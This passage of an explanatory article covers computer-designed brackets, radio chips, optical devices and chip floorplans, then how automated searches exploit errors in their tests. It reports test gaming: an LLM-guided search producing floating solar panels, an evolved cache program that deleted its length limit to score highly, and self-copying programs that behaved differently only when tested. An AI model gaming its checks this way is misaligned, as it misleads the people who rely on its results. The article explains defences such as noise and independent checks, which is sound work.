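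Goddard's guide allows engineers to use the highest stress one element away from a bolt, because the model treats the surface around the bolt as perfectly rigid, which creates an artificial stress peak. In the guide's example, this lowers the figure from 232.5 to 83 N/mm². With the required safety factor of 1.25, a part made of aluminium that yields at about 240 N/mm² would fail the check at the first figure and pass easily at the second. The EXCITE tests support the rule, since they also suggest that the raw peak overstates the danger about threefold. But the size of "one element" depends on the user's grid, so an engineer could choose a grid that hides a real stress peak.

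The calculation also wrongly predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the milled one, which proved significantly stronger. McClelland suspects that the material data caused the error. The figures for the milled aluminium were based on decades of testing, while those for the printed alloys came from manufacturers' data sheets.

None of the brackets was near its limit in the balloon's conditions. A stress of 14.8 N/mm² is about a sixteenth of the yield stress, so stiffness rather than strength determined the shape. A rocket launch would be harsher, with a load of about 65 g in any direction for a bracket and mirror assembly of this weight, according to Goddard's table. That is more than twenty times the sideways load of 3 g for which the software shaped the bracket, so the engineer would have to run the optimization again.

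### Thin members and planned flights

McClelland has applied the process to about 20 other parts, including an optical bench that replaced seven separate pieces with one. The parts that went through vibration tests survived the required loads. McClelland is also open about the weaknesses. In the NASA article, he says that "the algorithm can sometimes make structures too thin" and that a person has to look at the result. The guide gives several reasons to be careful:

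- A thin member needs at least two or three cubes across its thickness for an accurate calculation, and a large model may not have enough.
- Metal around the bolt holes of one lightweight design bent away from the cutter during milling.
- Goddard had little experience with the software's optional limits on buckling, and relied on checking for it afterwards.

According to the slides, the software's designs are only as good as the requirements somebody enters, but human designs have the same problem and are "no more robust against unplanned loads". McClelland notes that people spend a lifetime learning what looks right. Somebody who sees a long thin strut may ask what happens when a technician leans on it, even if the requirements don't include that load.

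Most published evidence about these parts comes from ground tests. NASA's article lists balloon observatories, space telescopes and the Mars Sample Return mission among the projects that had adopted them, and gives autumn 2023 as the earliest date for EXCITE's test flight. McClelland's *Evolved Structures* names Dragonfly, a planned mission to Saturn's moon Titan. Both sources describe plans, which are weaker evidence than a part that has returned from a flight.

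### Why printed metal can fall short

Printing is the obvious way to make a branching shape because no cutting tool has to reach inside the part. In the common process, a laser melts a pattern into a thin layer of metal powder, the machine spreads another layer on top, and the part is built upwards by repeating these steps. All the metal in the part has therefore melted and solidified in place, and its quality depends on the powder, the machine and the settings. McClelland warns that the same design in the same alloy can differ in strength from one supplier to another.

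A printed surface is rougher than a milled one. Half-melted grains stick to it, and sloping faces have small steps where the layers end. Morgan and colleagues, who studied how to print the GE finalists, assumed that any face less than 45° from the horizontal needs a temporary support underneath. Removing these supports leaves more marks. One finalist had hollow legs that would probably have needed supports inside, where nobody could have removed them.

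Roughness matters more as a part gets thinner. Suppose the outer 0.1 mm on each side of a wall is so uneven that it carries no load. A 10 mm wall loses 2% of its thickness and about 6% of its resistance to bending, which depends on the cube of the thickness. A 1.27 mm wall, the thinnest that GE allowed, loses 16% of its thickness and 40% of its bending resistance. An optimizer that removes all the spare material leaves many thin members, which makes the part more sensitive to roughness.

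Pores are the other common defect. They form where gas was trapped in the molten metal or where the laser failed to melt two layers together. The stress beside a small round hole through a plate is three times the stress elsewhere, and a flat, sharp-edged gap between layers raises it further. Under a single load, this extra stress often does little harm, because a ductile metal stretches slightly at the most stressed point and the surrounding metal carries more of the load. Repeated loads are more dangerous, because a fatigue crack can start at a pore or a surface groove and grow a little with every cycle.

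A single pull is therefore weak evidence of how long a printed part will last. The GE contest applied a few loads to each bracket, and McClelland's paper reports vibration and strength tests but no fatigue life. That omission is understandable for these two parts, because the GE bracket is used only during maintenance and the stresses in the EXCITE bracket are very low. It would be a serious gap for a part under high stress on every flight.

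Manufacturers can reduce the risk by heating the part under high gas pressure to close its pores, and by machining the surfaces where stress is highest. Goddard often avoids the problem by not printing. McClelland was surprised that workshops could easily mill most of the software's shapes. Printing was critical for only one part, a titanium mount about 600 mm long, because milling it would have wasted too much metal and machine time. The guide recommends milling for most applications, partly because a milled part in a familiar alloy is the cheapest and easiest to qualify for flight.

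### What a certificate requires

The strength rules for large airliners in the United States and Europe apply regardless of how an engineer arrived at a shape. The structure must carry the limit load, which is the highest load expected in service, without harmful permanent deformation. It must also carry 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds without failing.

A manufacturer can demonstrate this by calculation only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that type of structure. Otherwise it has to run tests, which can make an unfamiliar shape more expensive than a familiar one that is equally strong.

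If the failure of one member would destroy the structure, the calculation has to use a material strength that 99% of the material would reach, with 95% confidence. An average from a supplier's data sheet does not meet that standard. For printed metal, the manufacturer has to fix the machine, powder and settings, then test enough samples to show that the process gives consistent results. If a part's failure could destroy the aircraft, the manufacturer also has to show that fatigue, corrosion or a manufacturing defect will not cause that failure during the aircraft's life.

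These requirements help explain why the first approved parts were modest, such as GE's door bracket and a set of Airbus cabin panels. Materialise, which prints the panels for Airbus, says they are 15% lighter than conventional ones and are the first Airbus cabin parts with "full bionic design certification". The panels fill gaps in a cabin wall, where a crack would be only a nuisance.

NASA's safety factors are stricter than the airliner rules on yielding and slightly looser on breaking. A metal part generally has to carry 1.25 times the expected load without yielding and 1.4 times without breaking. Under Goddard's guide, engineers can use a supplier's strength figures for printed parts only in preliminary work. For a printed flight part, NASA's standard requires strength values from tests, and inspectors may also have to check inside it for flaws, for instance with an X-ray scan.

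## Do computer-designed radio chips, optical devices and chip layouts that nobody can explain work?

Engineers have manufactured computer-designed radio chips, optical devices and chip layouts, and they work. It is harder to establish that they work better than the best design a person or a simpler program could have produced. The radio and optical components are designed on grids of small squares using inverse design, which starts from the wanted behaviour and computes a structure that produces it. The finished patterns look random, so engineers often can't say what each part does, as they usually can with an optimized bracket. Google has also used automated search to arrange the blocks on its own processors.

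### A grid of metal squares

Besides transistors, a radio chip contains passive structures, metal shapes that guide, filter, split or combine signals without amplifying them. Many match one part of the circuit to the next, as the matching network of the ST5 helix did. Engineers usually choose a familiar template, such as a coil or a straight line of metal, and adjust its dimensions.

*Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) describes the alternative, in which a program divides the area into a grid of tiles and either fills each tile with metal or leaves it blank. An 18 × 18 grid allows 2³²⁴, or about 3 × 10⁹⁷, patterns. These include rough versions of the ordinary coils and lines, as well as patterns no engineer would draw, with isolated islands of metal and tiles that touch only at their corners.

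The search evaluates each pattern using its scattering parameters, which describe what happens to a wave that arrives at one of its ports. For a structure with two ports, *S*₁₁ is the ratio of the reflected wave to the incoming one, and *S*₂₁ is the ratio of the wave that leaves through the other port to the incoming one. Squaring the size of each ratio gives the fraction of power reflected or transmitted. If *S*₁₁ has a size of 0.2 and *S*₂₁ a size of 0.9, the structure reflects 4% of the power, transmits 81% and loses the remaining 15%, mostly as heat. A neat coil and a pattern that looks like a QR code are interchangeable in a circuit if they have the same scattering parameters at every frequency.

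Engineers usually find the scattering parameters by solving Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, throughout the structure. This is accurate but slow, and an evolutionary algorithm requires the parameters for thousands of patterns.

### The Princeton chips

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University got around this by training neural networks to predict the simulation's result. Its best-known paper, by Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues, appeared in Nature Communications in December 2024. According to DeepLearning.AI's account of the paper, *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, the researchers simulated a set of patterns and trained convolutional networks, a type commonly used on images, to predict each pattern's scattering parameters and how it radiates. The patterns were square grids of 20-micrometre tiles, ranging from 10 ×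 10 (200 micrometres wide) to 25 × 25 (500 micrometres wide), and each size had its own network.

The search began with 4,000 random patterns. The network predicted how each would behave, and the program compared the patterns in small groups and selected those closest to the target in each group. It changed the winners at random to make another 4,000 patterns and repeated the process. Designing a structure 300 micrometres wide took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods, so the new method was about 5,000 times as fast. The six minutes don't include producing the training set and training the network, which the researchers have to do before the first design.

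The group built some of its designs, including antennas and filters, and they performed much as the networks had predicted.

*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (Karahan, Liu and Sengupta, 2023) describes a complete amplifier whose output matching network is one of these patterns. The network was designed for 30 to 100 GHz. The amplifier's maximum output was between 16.7 and 19.5 dBm (about 47 to 89 milliwatts) from 30 to 94 GHz, nearly the whole intended range. Engineers express such a range as a share of its middle frequency. This one is 64 GHz wide and centered on 62 GHz, which gives 103%. The power-added efficiency, the share of the supply power that the amplifier adds to the signal, was between 16% and 24.7%.

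In later work, the group's software also chose the circuit around the pattern. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) describes a program that learns by trial and error how to arrange and size a circuit's components. Inverse design then generates the metal structures between them, producing a layout ready for manufacture. The group has built and measured chips designed this way. In *AI-Enabled End-to-End Design in RFICs with Controllable Architectural Style*, Zhou, Karahan and colleagues (2026) applied automated design to low-noise amplifiers, which boost faint incoming signals. They let the user choose a style between "classical" and "non-intuitive", so automated designs need not look odd.

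Reports differ on how well these chips compare with human designs. Sengupta wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, as summarized in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026). Electronics For You reports more cautiously that the layouts matched those of experienced engineers and outperformed them in some cases.

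Such comparisons are difficult because amplifiers differ in many ways at once. *Topology-Optimized Nonintuitive Multilayered mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* reports prototypes with a peak efficiency above 30% and an output above 17.3 dBm (54 milliwatts). Their layouts also came from an algorithm and look just as strange. Their peak efficiency is higher than the 2023 Princeton amplifier's, but they were designed for the W band, roughly 75 to 110 GHz. The Princeton amplifier had to cover a threefold range of frequencies, which usually lowers efficiency. A transistor from a better manufacturing process can also improve an amplifier, regardless of how the metal around it is designed.

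To isolate the benefit of the pattern, an engineer would have to compare it with the best network that could be drawn by hand in the same area, using the same transistors, process and frequency range. Only the network's scattering parameters matter to the rest of the circuit, so any advantage would have to come from values that the familiar templates can't reach. A bandwidth of 103% makes this plausible, but the measurements of the finished amplifier do not prove it.

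Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, reports on a related method from the University of Southern California that is meant to find designs traditional chip engineering could never reach. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) describes another method, for circuit boards, where closely spaced lines need details finer than one tile. The method represents these details with values between metal and blank, and it handles several layers of metal.

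### What "nobody understands it" means here

"Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said of the shapes, according to SciTechDaily. Maxwell's equations predict the behaviour of these pixel patterns well, whereas Thompson's tone detector never worked in simulation. But engineers have no short description of the patterns in terms of parts they know, and they need one most when a design fails.

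Some designs fail. SciTechDaily mentions faulty arrangements that human designers have to correct. Zhou and Sengupta write that when a search misses its target, or a chip's performance shifts after manufacture, engineers have no established way to find out what went wrong. They add that how the patterns work "has received little study".

They tried to fill this gap with a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They gave it each pattern as a grid of text characters, without a calculator, a simulator or any other tool, and asked for an equivalent circuit, a diagram of ordinary components that would behave the same way. Of the 22 patterns, eight came from an evolutionary search, five were random, one was a straight line and eight were loops drawn by hand. The model identified the connections correctly in all 22, though it missed one isolated tile. It described one of the evolved patterns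 as a ladder of inductors and capacitors followed by an inductor to ground, a textbook arrangement.

The circuits the model proposed had roughly the right behaviour at the wrong frequencies. For the evolved patterns, it usually predicted features at frequencies about 16% too low. Multiplying every inductance and capacitance in a circuit by 1.19 lowers its frequencies by the same factor without otherwise changing its behaviour, so the model may have identified the right components but overestimated their values. Correcting for this shift cut the average error from 0.28 to 0.08, on a scale where zero is perfect. Zhou and Sengupta caution that they calculated the correction from the same few patterns they tested it on. The model was also poor at guessing a pattern's purpose, and its estimates of the design frequency were far too high for all five 40 GHz patterns.

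Even so, the test suggests that at least some of these patterns are familiar circuits with irregular outlines. Zhou and Sengupta mention supporting evidence from another group, which measured the electric field just above a pixelated filter. The currents in that filter resembled those in coupled lines and stubs, which engineers have long used.

In a second test, the model had to repair seven evolved patterns that missed their specifications. It could change at most 12 tiles and request five simulations for each pattern. It improved all seven, and five then met their specifications. One pattern contained a large patch of metal connected only to ground. The model changed two tiles to disconnect the patch from ground and join it to the signal path, where it added capacitance. This reduced the loss from 0.80 to 0.46 dB, so the structure wasted about 10% of the power instead of 17%. The model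 had predicted 0.42 dB, so it seems to have correctly identified the patch's effect.

These repairs were only simulated. Zhou and Sengupta also didn't check how many of the patterns an ordinary search would have repaired with the same number of changes and simulations. The result therefore shows that the reading is useful, but not that it is the best way to fix a pattern.

### Splitting two colours of light

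The radio engineers took the idea of inverse design from optics. Alexander Piggott, Jelena Vučković and colleagues at Stanford University built a well-known early example, described in *Inverse design and demonstration of a compact and broadband on-chip wavelength demultiplexer* (2015). Infrared light of two wavelengths, 1,300 and 1,550 nanometres, enters the device through one silicon channel, and each wavelength leaves through its own channel. The device is a square of silicon 2.8 micrometres wide, less than twice the longer wavelength, with an irregular pattern of holes.

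Optical designers usually calculate slopes instead of predicting the fields with a neural network. Written for a grid, Maxwell's equations have the form

**Ae** = **b**,

where **b** describes the incoming light, **e** lists the electric field at every point, and **A** depends on the material at every point. The designer wants to increase the light in the right output, which is a weighted sum of the fields there, *g* = **c**ᵀ**e**. Differentiating the first equation with respect to the material at point *i*, with **A**′ for the change in **A**, gives

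*g*′ = −**c**ᵀ**A**⁻¹**A**′**e** = −**a**ᵀ**A**′**e**, where **A**ᵀ**a** = **c**.

The new quantity **a** is the adjoint field, the field that would result from sending light backwards into the device from the output. Because **A**′ involves only point *i*, the slope there is proportional to the product of the forward and adjoint fields at that point. Two simulations therefore give the slopes for every point, however many there are. The stiffness calculation for a beam needed only one simulation because the force on the beam and the measure of its performance were the same list of numbers, so the adjoint solution was the one the program already had.

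The splitter's measured loss was about 2 dB, so roughly 63% of the light reached the correct output. The light in the wrong output was at least 11 dB weaker, or at most about 8% as strong. Both figures held over a band more than 100 nanometres wide. The device works, and its small size was the main achievement. Its loss would matter in a longer optical circuit, since ten devices in a row would pass on only about 1% of the light (0.63¹⁰).

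Manufacturing errors can change the size of such a device or misplace its edges. If every dimension comes out 1% too large, the response moves to wavelengths about 1% longer, because Maxwell's equations contain no fixed length. At 1,550 nanometres that is a shift of about 16 nanometres, which a device with a 100-nanometre band can tolerate. Misplaced edges do more harm because they change the pattern's shape as well as its size. If etching removes 10 nanometres too much from each side, a strip 1,000 nanometres wide loses 2% of its width and one 100 nanometres wide loses 20%. Designers can allow for this by setting a minimum width or by using the robust formulation that removes one-point hinges from compliant mechanisms.

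### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only in a computer

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2025) presents detector designs that nobody has built. A gravitational wave slightly stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in another. Existing detectors, such as LIGO in the United States, send laser light along two perpendicular arms several kilometres long and combine the returning beams, which reveals changes in length far smaller than a proton. The physicists gave a program a general layout of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters with adjustable properties, and it searched for arrangements that would be more sensitive.

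They report layouts that would let a detector observe events in up to 50 times the volume of space covered by the best designs then known. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a detector with 50 times the volume could detect events about 3.7 times as far away (3.7³ ≈ 50).

Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that the early layouts were a mess with no symmetry, and that the team needed months to work out what one of them did. It had an additional three-kilometre ring in which the light circulated before reaching the sensor. The team recognized that Russian physicists had proposed this way of reducing quantum noise decades earlier, though nobody had tried it. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive if its designers had known about the idea. That would have increased the observable volume by a third to a half, a valuable gain but much smaller than a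 fiftyfold increase.

The search included practical limits, such as on the power of the light in the detector, but this kind of simulation assumes that every mirror is already in its correct position. In a real detector, control systems have to move the suspended mirrors into position and hold them there while the ground shakes and the laser heats the glass. More mirrors and light paths make this harder and give stray light more ways to reach the sensor. The predicted gain is therefore best read as what a layout could achieve if engineers could build and control it. A small prototype would be the obvious next test, because measurements made the splitter and the radio chips credible.

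### Google's chip floorplans

A processor's floorplan determines the positions of its large blocks, called macros. Most macros are memories, and many thousands of small logic cells fill the space around them. A bad floorplan makes the wires longer, which makes the chip slower, larger or less power-efficient. The chip still computes the same results as long as the wires fit and the signals arrive in time.

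*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by researchers at Google, describes a neural network that places the macros one at a time and learns from a score. The score combines estimated wire length with measures of crowding. To estimate the wire length for each group of points that have to be connected, the program adds the width and height of the smallest rectangle around them. For example, three points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4) fit in a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. The researchers published the method in Nature in 2021, and Google later named it AlphaChip.

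The 2020 paper compared the network with human experts, an academic program called RePlAce and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing changes a layout at random and keeps every improvement, much as Rechenberg and Schwefel did with their plate. It also accepts a change that makes the score worse by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* falls during the run. If Δ is 1, the program accepts the change 37% of the time at *T* = 1 but less than 1% of the time at *T* = 0.2. It can therefore escape from a local optimum early on, and later it rarely accepts a worse layout. Google's researchers reported that their network produced layouts as good as or better than those of experts in under six hours.

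Google said in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip to place blocks in three generations of its Tensor Processing Units, the processors that run neural networks in its data centres. It reported that the number of blocks AlphaChip placed rose from 10 to 25 over those generations, and that the wires were 3 to 6% shorter on average than in its engineers' layouts. The processors work, but that is weak evidence that the floorplans are good, because many other floorplans would also have produced working processors. The comparison of wire lengths is more relevant, but outsiders can't repeat it because the blocks and the engineers' layouts are not public.

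Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, ran Google's published code on other circuits. In 2023 they reported that simulated annealing and human experts generally did better than Google's network, and argued that Google had compared it with weak versions of the alternatives. Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean of Google replied in 2024 in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They said the critics had not first trained the network on other chips, which was central to the method, and had also used far less computing power, stopped the training too early and chosen circuits unlike modern chips.

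Those objections were serious, because the network depends on learning from experience. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised to cover events up to November 2025) responds to several of them. The study trained AlphaChip from scratch on all its circuits, and also started from the pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024. It also improved the simulated annealing by running many searches in parallel and using "go with the winners", a 1994 technique that replaces the less successful searches with copies of the better ones.

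Simulated annealing and the human layouts still outperformed AlphaChip. One test circuit is especially relevant because it had 532 macros, and Google had pointed out that its engineers used AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500. On this circuit, which used a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, simulated annealing produced shorter estimated wires and a better overall score than AlphaChip, using a fraction of the time and computing resources.

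The same paper reports no known successful reproduction of the Nature results by another group in a journal or at a conference. It leaves open whether older search methods will stay ahead of neural networks on problems of this kind. The results on its test circuits also can't rule out that AlphaChip does better inside Google, where the network can learn from many similar blocks. But the evidence that outsiders can check favours the critics, because the critics tested the released network against a stronger competitor. Both sides agree that a layout should be judged by the speed, power and area of the finished chip, which estimated wire length only partly predicts.

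By 2026, work on reinforcement learning for chip layout had extended beyond Google's disputed AlphaChip. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first method to treat macro placement as a reinforcement learning task, and lists several later ones. It also criticizes AlphaChip for needing too many trials. As a remedy, it favours learning the scoring rule from experts' layouts, which reflect concerns such as power supply and room for wiring as well as wire length.

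## Why does automated search exploit errors in its test, and what exposes them?

Google's program ranked chip layouts by estimated wire length, and the Princeton group ranked metal patterns by a neural network's prediction. Most searches rely on estimates like these because nobody can build and measure a million candidates. Some estimates make a design look better than it is, and others make it look worse. A program that keeps the candidate with the best estimate therefore favours overrated designs as well as good ones, even when the errors average out to zero over all designs.

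### How much of the winning score is error?

Suppose a candidate's score *s* is the sum of its true quality *q* and an error *e*:

*s* = *q* + *e*

Let *q* and *e* be independent, each with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 1,000 candidates averages about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

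Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any high score is error. The winner's true quality is only about 2.3. The best design among the 1,000 has a true quality of about 3.2, but the search usually selects another design whose error raises its score more. With a million candidates, the winner scores about 6.9 and its error rises to about 3.4.

Engineers often check a simulator by comparing its predictions with measurements of ordinary designs. Here they would find an average error of zero and a typical error of about 1, and they could reasonably trust the simulator for such designs. But the winning design's error would be two or three times the typical error, and would almost always make the design look better than it is. A winning design's reality gap therefore tends to be much wider than a check on ordinary designs suggests.

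Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in business decisions. If three projects are all worth exactly zero and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. A manager who picks that project will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. As a remedy, Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what people knew about such projects beforehand. If σ*q* and σ*e* are the standard deviations of quality and error, the share of a score to believe is

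σ*q*²/(σ*q*² + σ*e*²).

In the example, this share is one half, so an engineer should expect a true quality of 2.3 from a design that scores 4.6. The adjustment shrinks all the scores by the same proportion, so it corrects the expectation but doesn't change which design wins. A more accurate simulator also improves the choice. If the error's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, the share rises to 80%, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected true quality of 2.9.

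Smith and Winkler made an error in one of their own simulations, and in 2007 they corrected some of their figures for the expected disappointment. The general pattern remained, with less disappointment when the options' true values are further apart.

### Rare faults and gradual ones

With normally distributed errors, a longer search still helps, because the winner's true quality rises along with its error. Rare, large errors can reverse this. Suppose one design in 10,000 triggers a fault that adds 20 points to its score. A search of 1,000 candidates has only about a 10% chance of including such a design, but a search of a million includes about 100, and one of them will almost certainly win. The best-scoring of those 100 scores about 23.5 but has a true quality of about 1.8, which is worse than that of the typical winner when a search of 1,000 includes no design with the fault.

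A step-by-step search can learn to exploit a large fault in its test gradually, rather than having to hit it by luck. If a slight use of the fault raises the score slightly, selection keeps it, and later mutations can increase it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. Some swam at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

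The simulator advanced time by Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during a short step *h* and then recalculates them. The resulting error is easiest to see for a weight swinging on a spring, with position *x*, velocity *v* and a rate of ω radians per second. One Euler step changes *x* to *x* + *hv* and *v* to *v* − *h*ω²*x*. Putting the new values into the energy, ½(*v*² + ω²*x*²) per unit of mass, multiplies it by

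1 + *h*²ω².

A real swinging weight gains no energy, but Euler's method adds some at every step of a simulation. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the gain per step is about 0.4% for a weight that swings once a second and about 10% for one that swings five times a second. A slightly faster twitch would gain slightly more energy from this error, so the search could move from ordinary swimming to physically impossible swimming through small improvements. The error was unintentional, and Euler's method had worked well for typical motion.

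By the time Sims published the work in 1994, the simulator used a more accurate method that adjusted its steps to limit error. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, or even rounding errors.

### Zero force and a 23-metre lens

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspicious. Lehman and colleagues report that these controllers produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

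The same collection describes an evolved optical design that contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. The task came from a 1990 competition to design a lens system with four elements. *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, a set of slides by Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007), gives the design's length as 23 metres and its blur spot as 0.00167 mm across, 23% smaller than the best human entry's 0.00218 mm. Lehman and colleagues say it was better by a factor of two, but that figure probably comes from a different lens that the same group evolved. A second evolutionary algorithm found a lens of ordinary size for the same task, but its blur spot was 0.00393 mm, which put it in the middle of the human entries.

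The score for the 23-metre lens included no penalty for length, which human competitors knew to limit without being told. Nothing suggests that the optical calculation was wrong. A more accurate simulator would have given the lens the same high score, but it would have exposed Feldt's controllers immediately.

Fixing one error in a test may only lead the search to exploit another. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the search found another impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

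Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising. The collection is good evidence that such exploits occur in many kinds of simulator, but not of how often they occur.

### Solar panels in mid-air

In a recent case, the changes came from a language model instead of random mutation. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) looked for arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy in a day than a flat panel (*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*). The model rewrote the program that generated an arrangement, and a simulator calculated how much energy the arrangement would collect in Boston on 21 June.

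The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some included panels that hung in the air without support, letting light pass underneath. The simulator calculated only light, so the missing supports did not affect the score. The researchers added a check that starts with the panels touching the ground, follows shared corners from panel to panel, and penalizes any design with panels it can't reach.

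The next search exploited an error in the simulator's optics. The simulator decides whether a point is in shadow by tracing a ray towards the sun and checking whether it hits another panel. This check failed for panels less than a millimetre apart, so light passed through one panel and reached the next. Designs made of tiny slivers and stacked panels could therefore collect the same light several times.

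After both corrections, the best design collected 2.9% more than an open cube with the same panel area, which people had designed by 2012. It collected about 2.3 times as much as a flat panel, down from the original factor of four. These figures are still calculated, not measured, and an undiscovered error of a few per cent could account for the whole lead over the cube.

Brenner and colleagues found the exploits by having a coding agent and a human expert examine the results after each search. This catches an exploit if the design looks wrong to one of them. Physical limits can catch some that they miss. For example, solar panels can't collect more energy than the sunlight that reaches them, so any score above that limit is false. *NeutronGym* (2026), which has language-model agents design neutron instruments, uses a conservation law that limits intensity. But a false score below such a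 limit still passes.

An exploit can also be a tiny change to a program. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the evolved programs had to choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space was short. In two of four early runs, a mutation removed the few characters of code that cut the list of parts to the permitted length. The programs then kept everything and scored 95.6, the same score as with no compression. The researchers noticed the fault when they inspected the output, and then made the evaluator check the output's length.

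### Adding noise to the simulator

Random noise can remove designs that depend on an exact coincidence, because the coincidence rarely happens twice. The ST5 group used this idea when it varied the joint angles of its antennas. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey ran the classic test of the method in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995). They evolved neural networks to make the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, either avoid obstacles or find a lamp.

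They first measured how the real robot's sensors and motors behaved and fitted a simulation to the measurements. They then evolved controllers with no noise, with as much noise as they had measured, and with twice as much, in five runs for each task and noise level. Finally they loaded the controllers into the real robot and rated, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation:

| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Finding the lamp |
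|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

One controller evolved in a simulation without noise circled the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned by the same angle twice, so it drifted off its route, and because its controller ignored the sensors on one side, it hit obstacles.

Too much simulated noise caused a different problem. One lamp-seeking controller drove forward only when the signals from both its light sensors passed a threshold. When it faced the lamp, both signals fell just short, but the doubled noise often pushed them over. The real robot's noise was too weak to do this, so the robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp.

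The ratings were subjective and each average came from only five runs, but the measured noise level scored best in both tasks. Jakobi and colleagues acknowledge that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than most robots. Noise also can't stop a search from exploiting an error that doesn't depend on exact values. Sims's swimmers, for example, would have kept gaining energy from fast twitches even if their speed had varied randomly.

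### Predicting which designs will transfer

*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a search method that accounts for where the simulator is unreliable. The experimenters run a few candidates on the real robot and measure how much each one's behaviour differs from the simulation. A program then learns to predict this difference from a description of a candidate, and the search looks for designs with a high simulated score and a small predicted difference. It may therefore prefer a gait that covers 8 metres in simulation with a small predicted difference to one that covers 10 metres with a large one.

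The prediction is learned from only a few tests, so a long search can find designs for which it is wrong. Further tests on the robot can correct it, but each takes time. Like scoring designs both in a simulator and on a chip, the method also steers the search away from good designs that the simulator can't represent, such as Thompson's tone detector.

### Second solvers and real hardware

A second simulator is most useful when its errors are independent of the first one's. In the example at the start, such a simulator would on average score the winner of 1,000 candidates at 2.3, its true quality, instead of 4.6. If the two programs share most of their assumptions and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second would score the winner at about 4.1 and seem to confirm the first. The ST5 group's second antenna program had this weakness because it used the same general method as the first.

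*AI agents can redesign engineering parts with more than a thousand CAD parameters* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) describes checking a design in a model that the agent had no access to. GPT-6 Astra redesigned a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that a balloon expands inside a blood vessel, using a model of the expansion alone that took about two hours per run. In that model, one of its designs had 25% less strain in the bends than the original. The separate model also included crimping the stent onto the balloon and damage to the metal, and took 17 to 39 hours. In it, the design still had 14% less strain than the original. Part of the gap between the two results may come from the added crimping rather than from error in the faster model. The agent's final design, which had 32% less strain in the faster model, was not tested in the slower one.

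A check is useful only while the search doesn't use it to select designs. Charles Ofria learned this in an experiment with self-copying computer programs, which Lehman and colleagues also describe. Ofria wanted to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, so the system measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and mutants that stopped copying when they received those inputs survived. After Ofria made the inputs random, mutants that sped up only some of the time still passed the test.

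In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers replace the least reliable part of a simulation with the real component. Thompson evolved a robot controller this way, using the real circuit and motors but simulated sonar readings. Jakobi and colleagues report that it transferred well, with some discrepancies. They also describe an earlier attempt in which controllers evolved in simulation worked badly on a Khepera robot until the search continued for a few generations on the robot itself. Using real hardware removes the simulator's errors, but the evolved design may then depend on quirks of one device and its test setup, as Layzell's evolved radio did.

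### Which test exposes which fault

| Suspected fault | Test | What a pass cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | Finer mesh, shorter time steps or a second solver | That the model includes all the physics and loads that matter |
| Dependence on one device or bench | Other specimens, and another laboratory | That every later specimen will work |
| Narrow working conditions | Changed temperature, load or dimensions | That the design tolerates conditions or combinations nobody tried |
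| Rare failures | Long runs | That there are no failures too rare for the length of the run |

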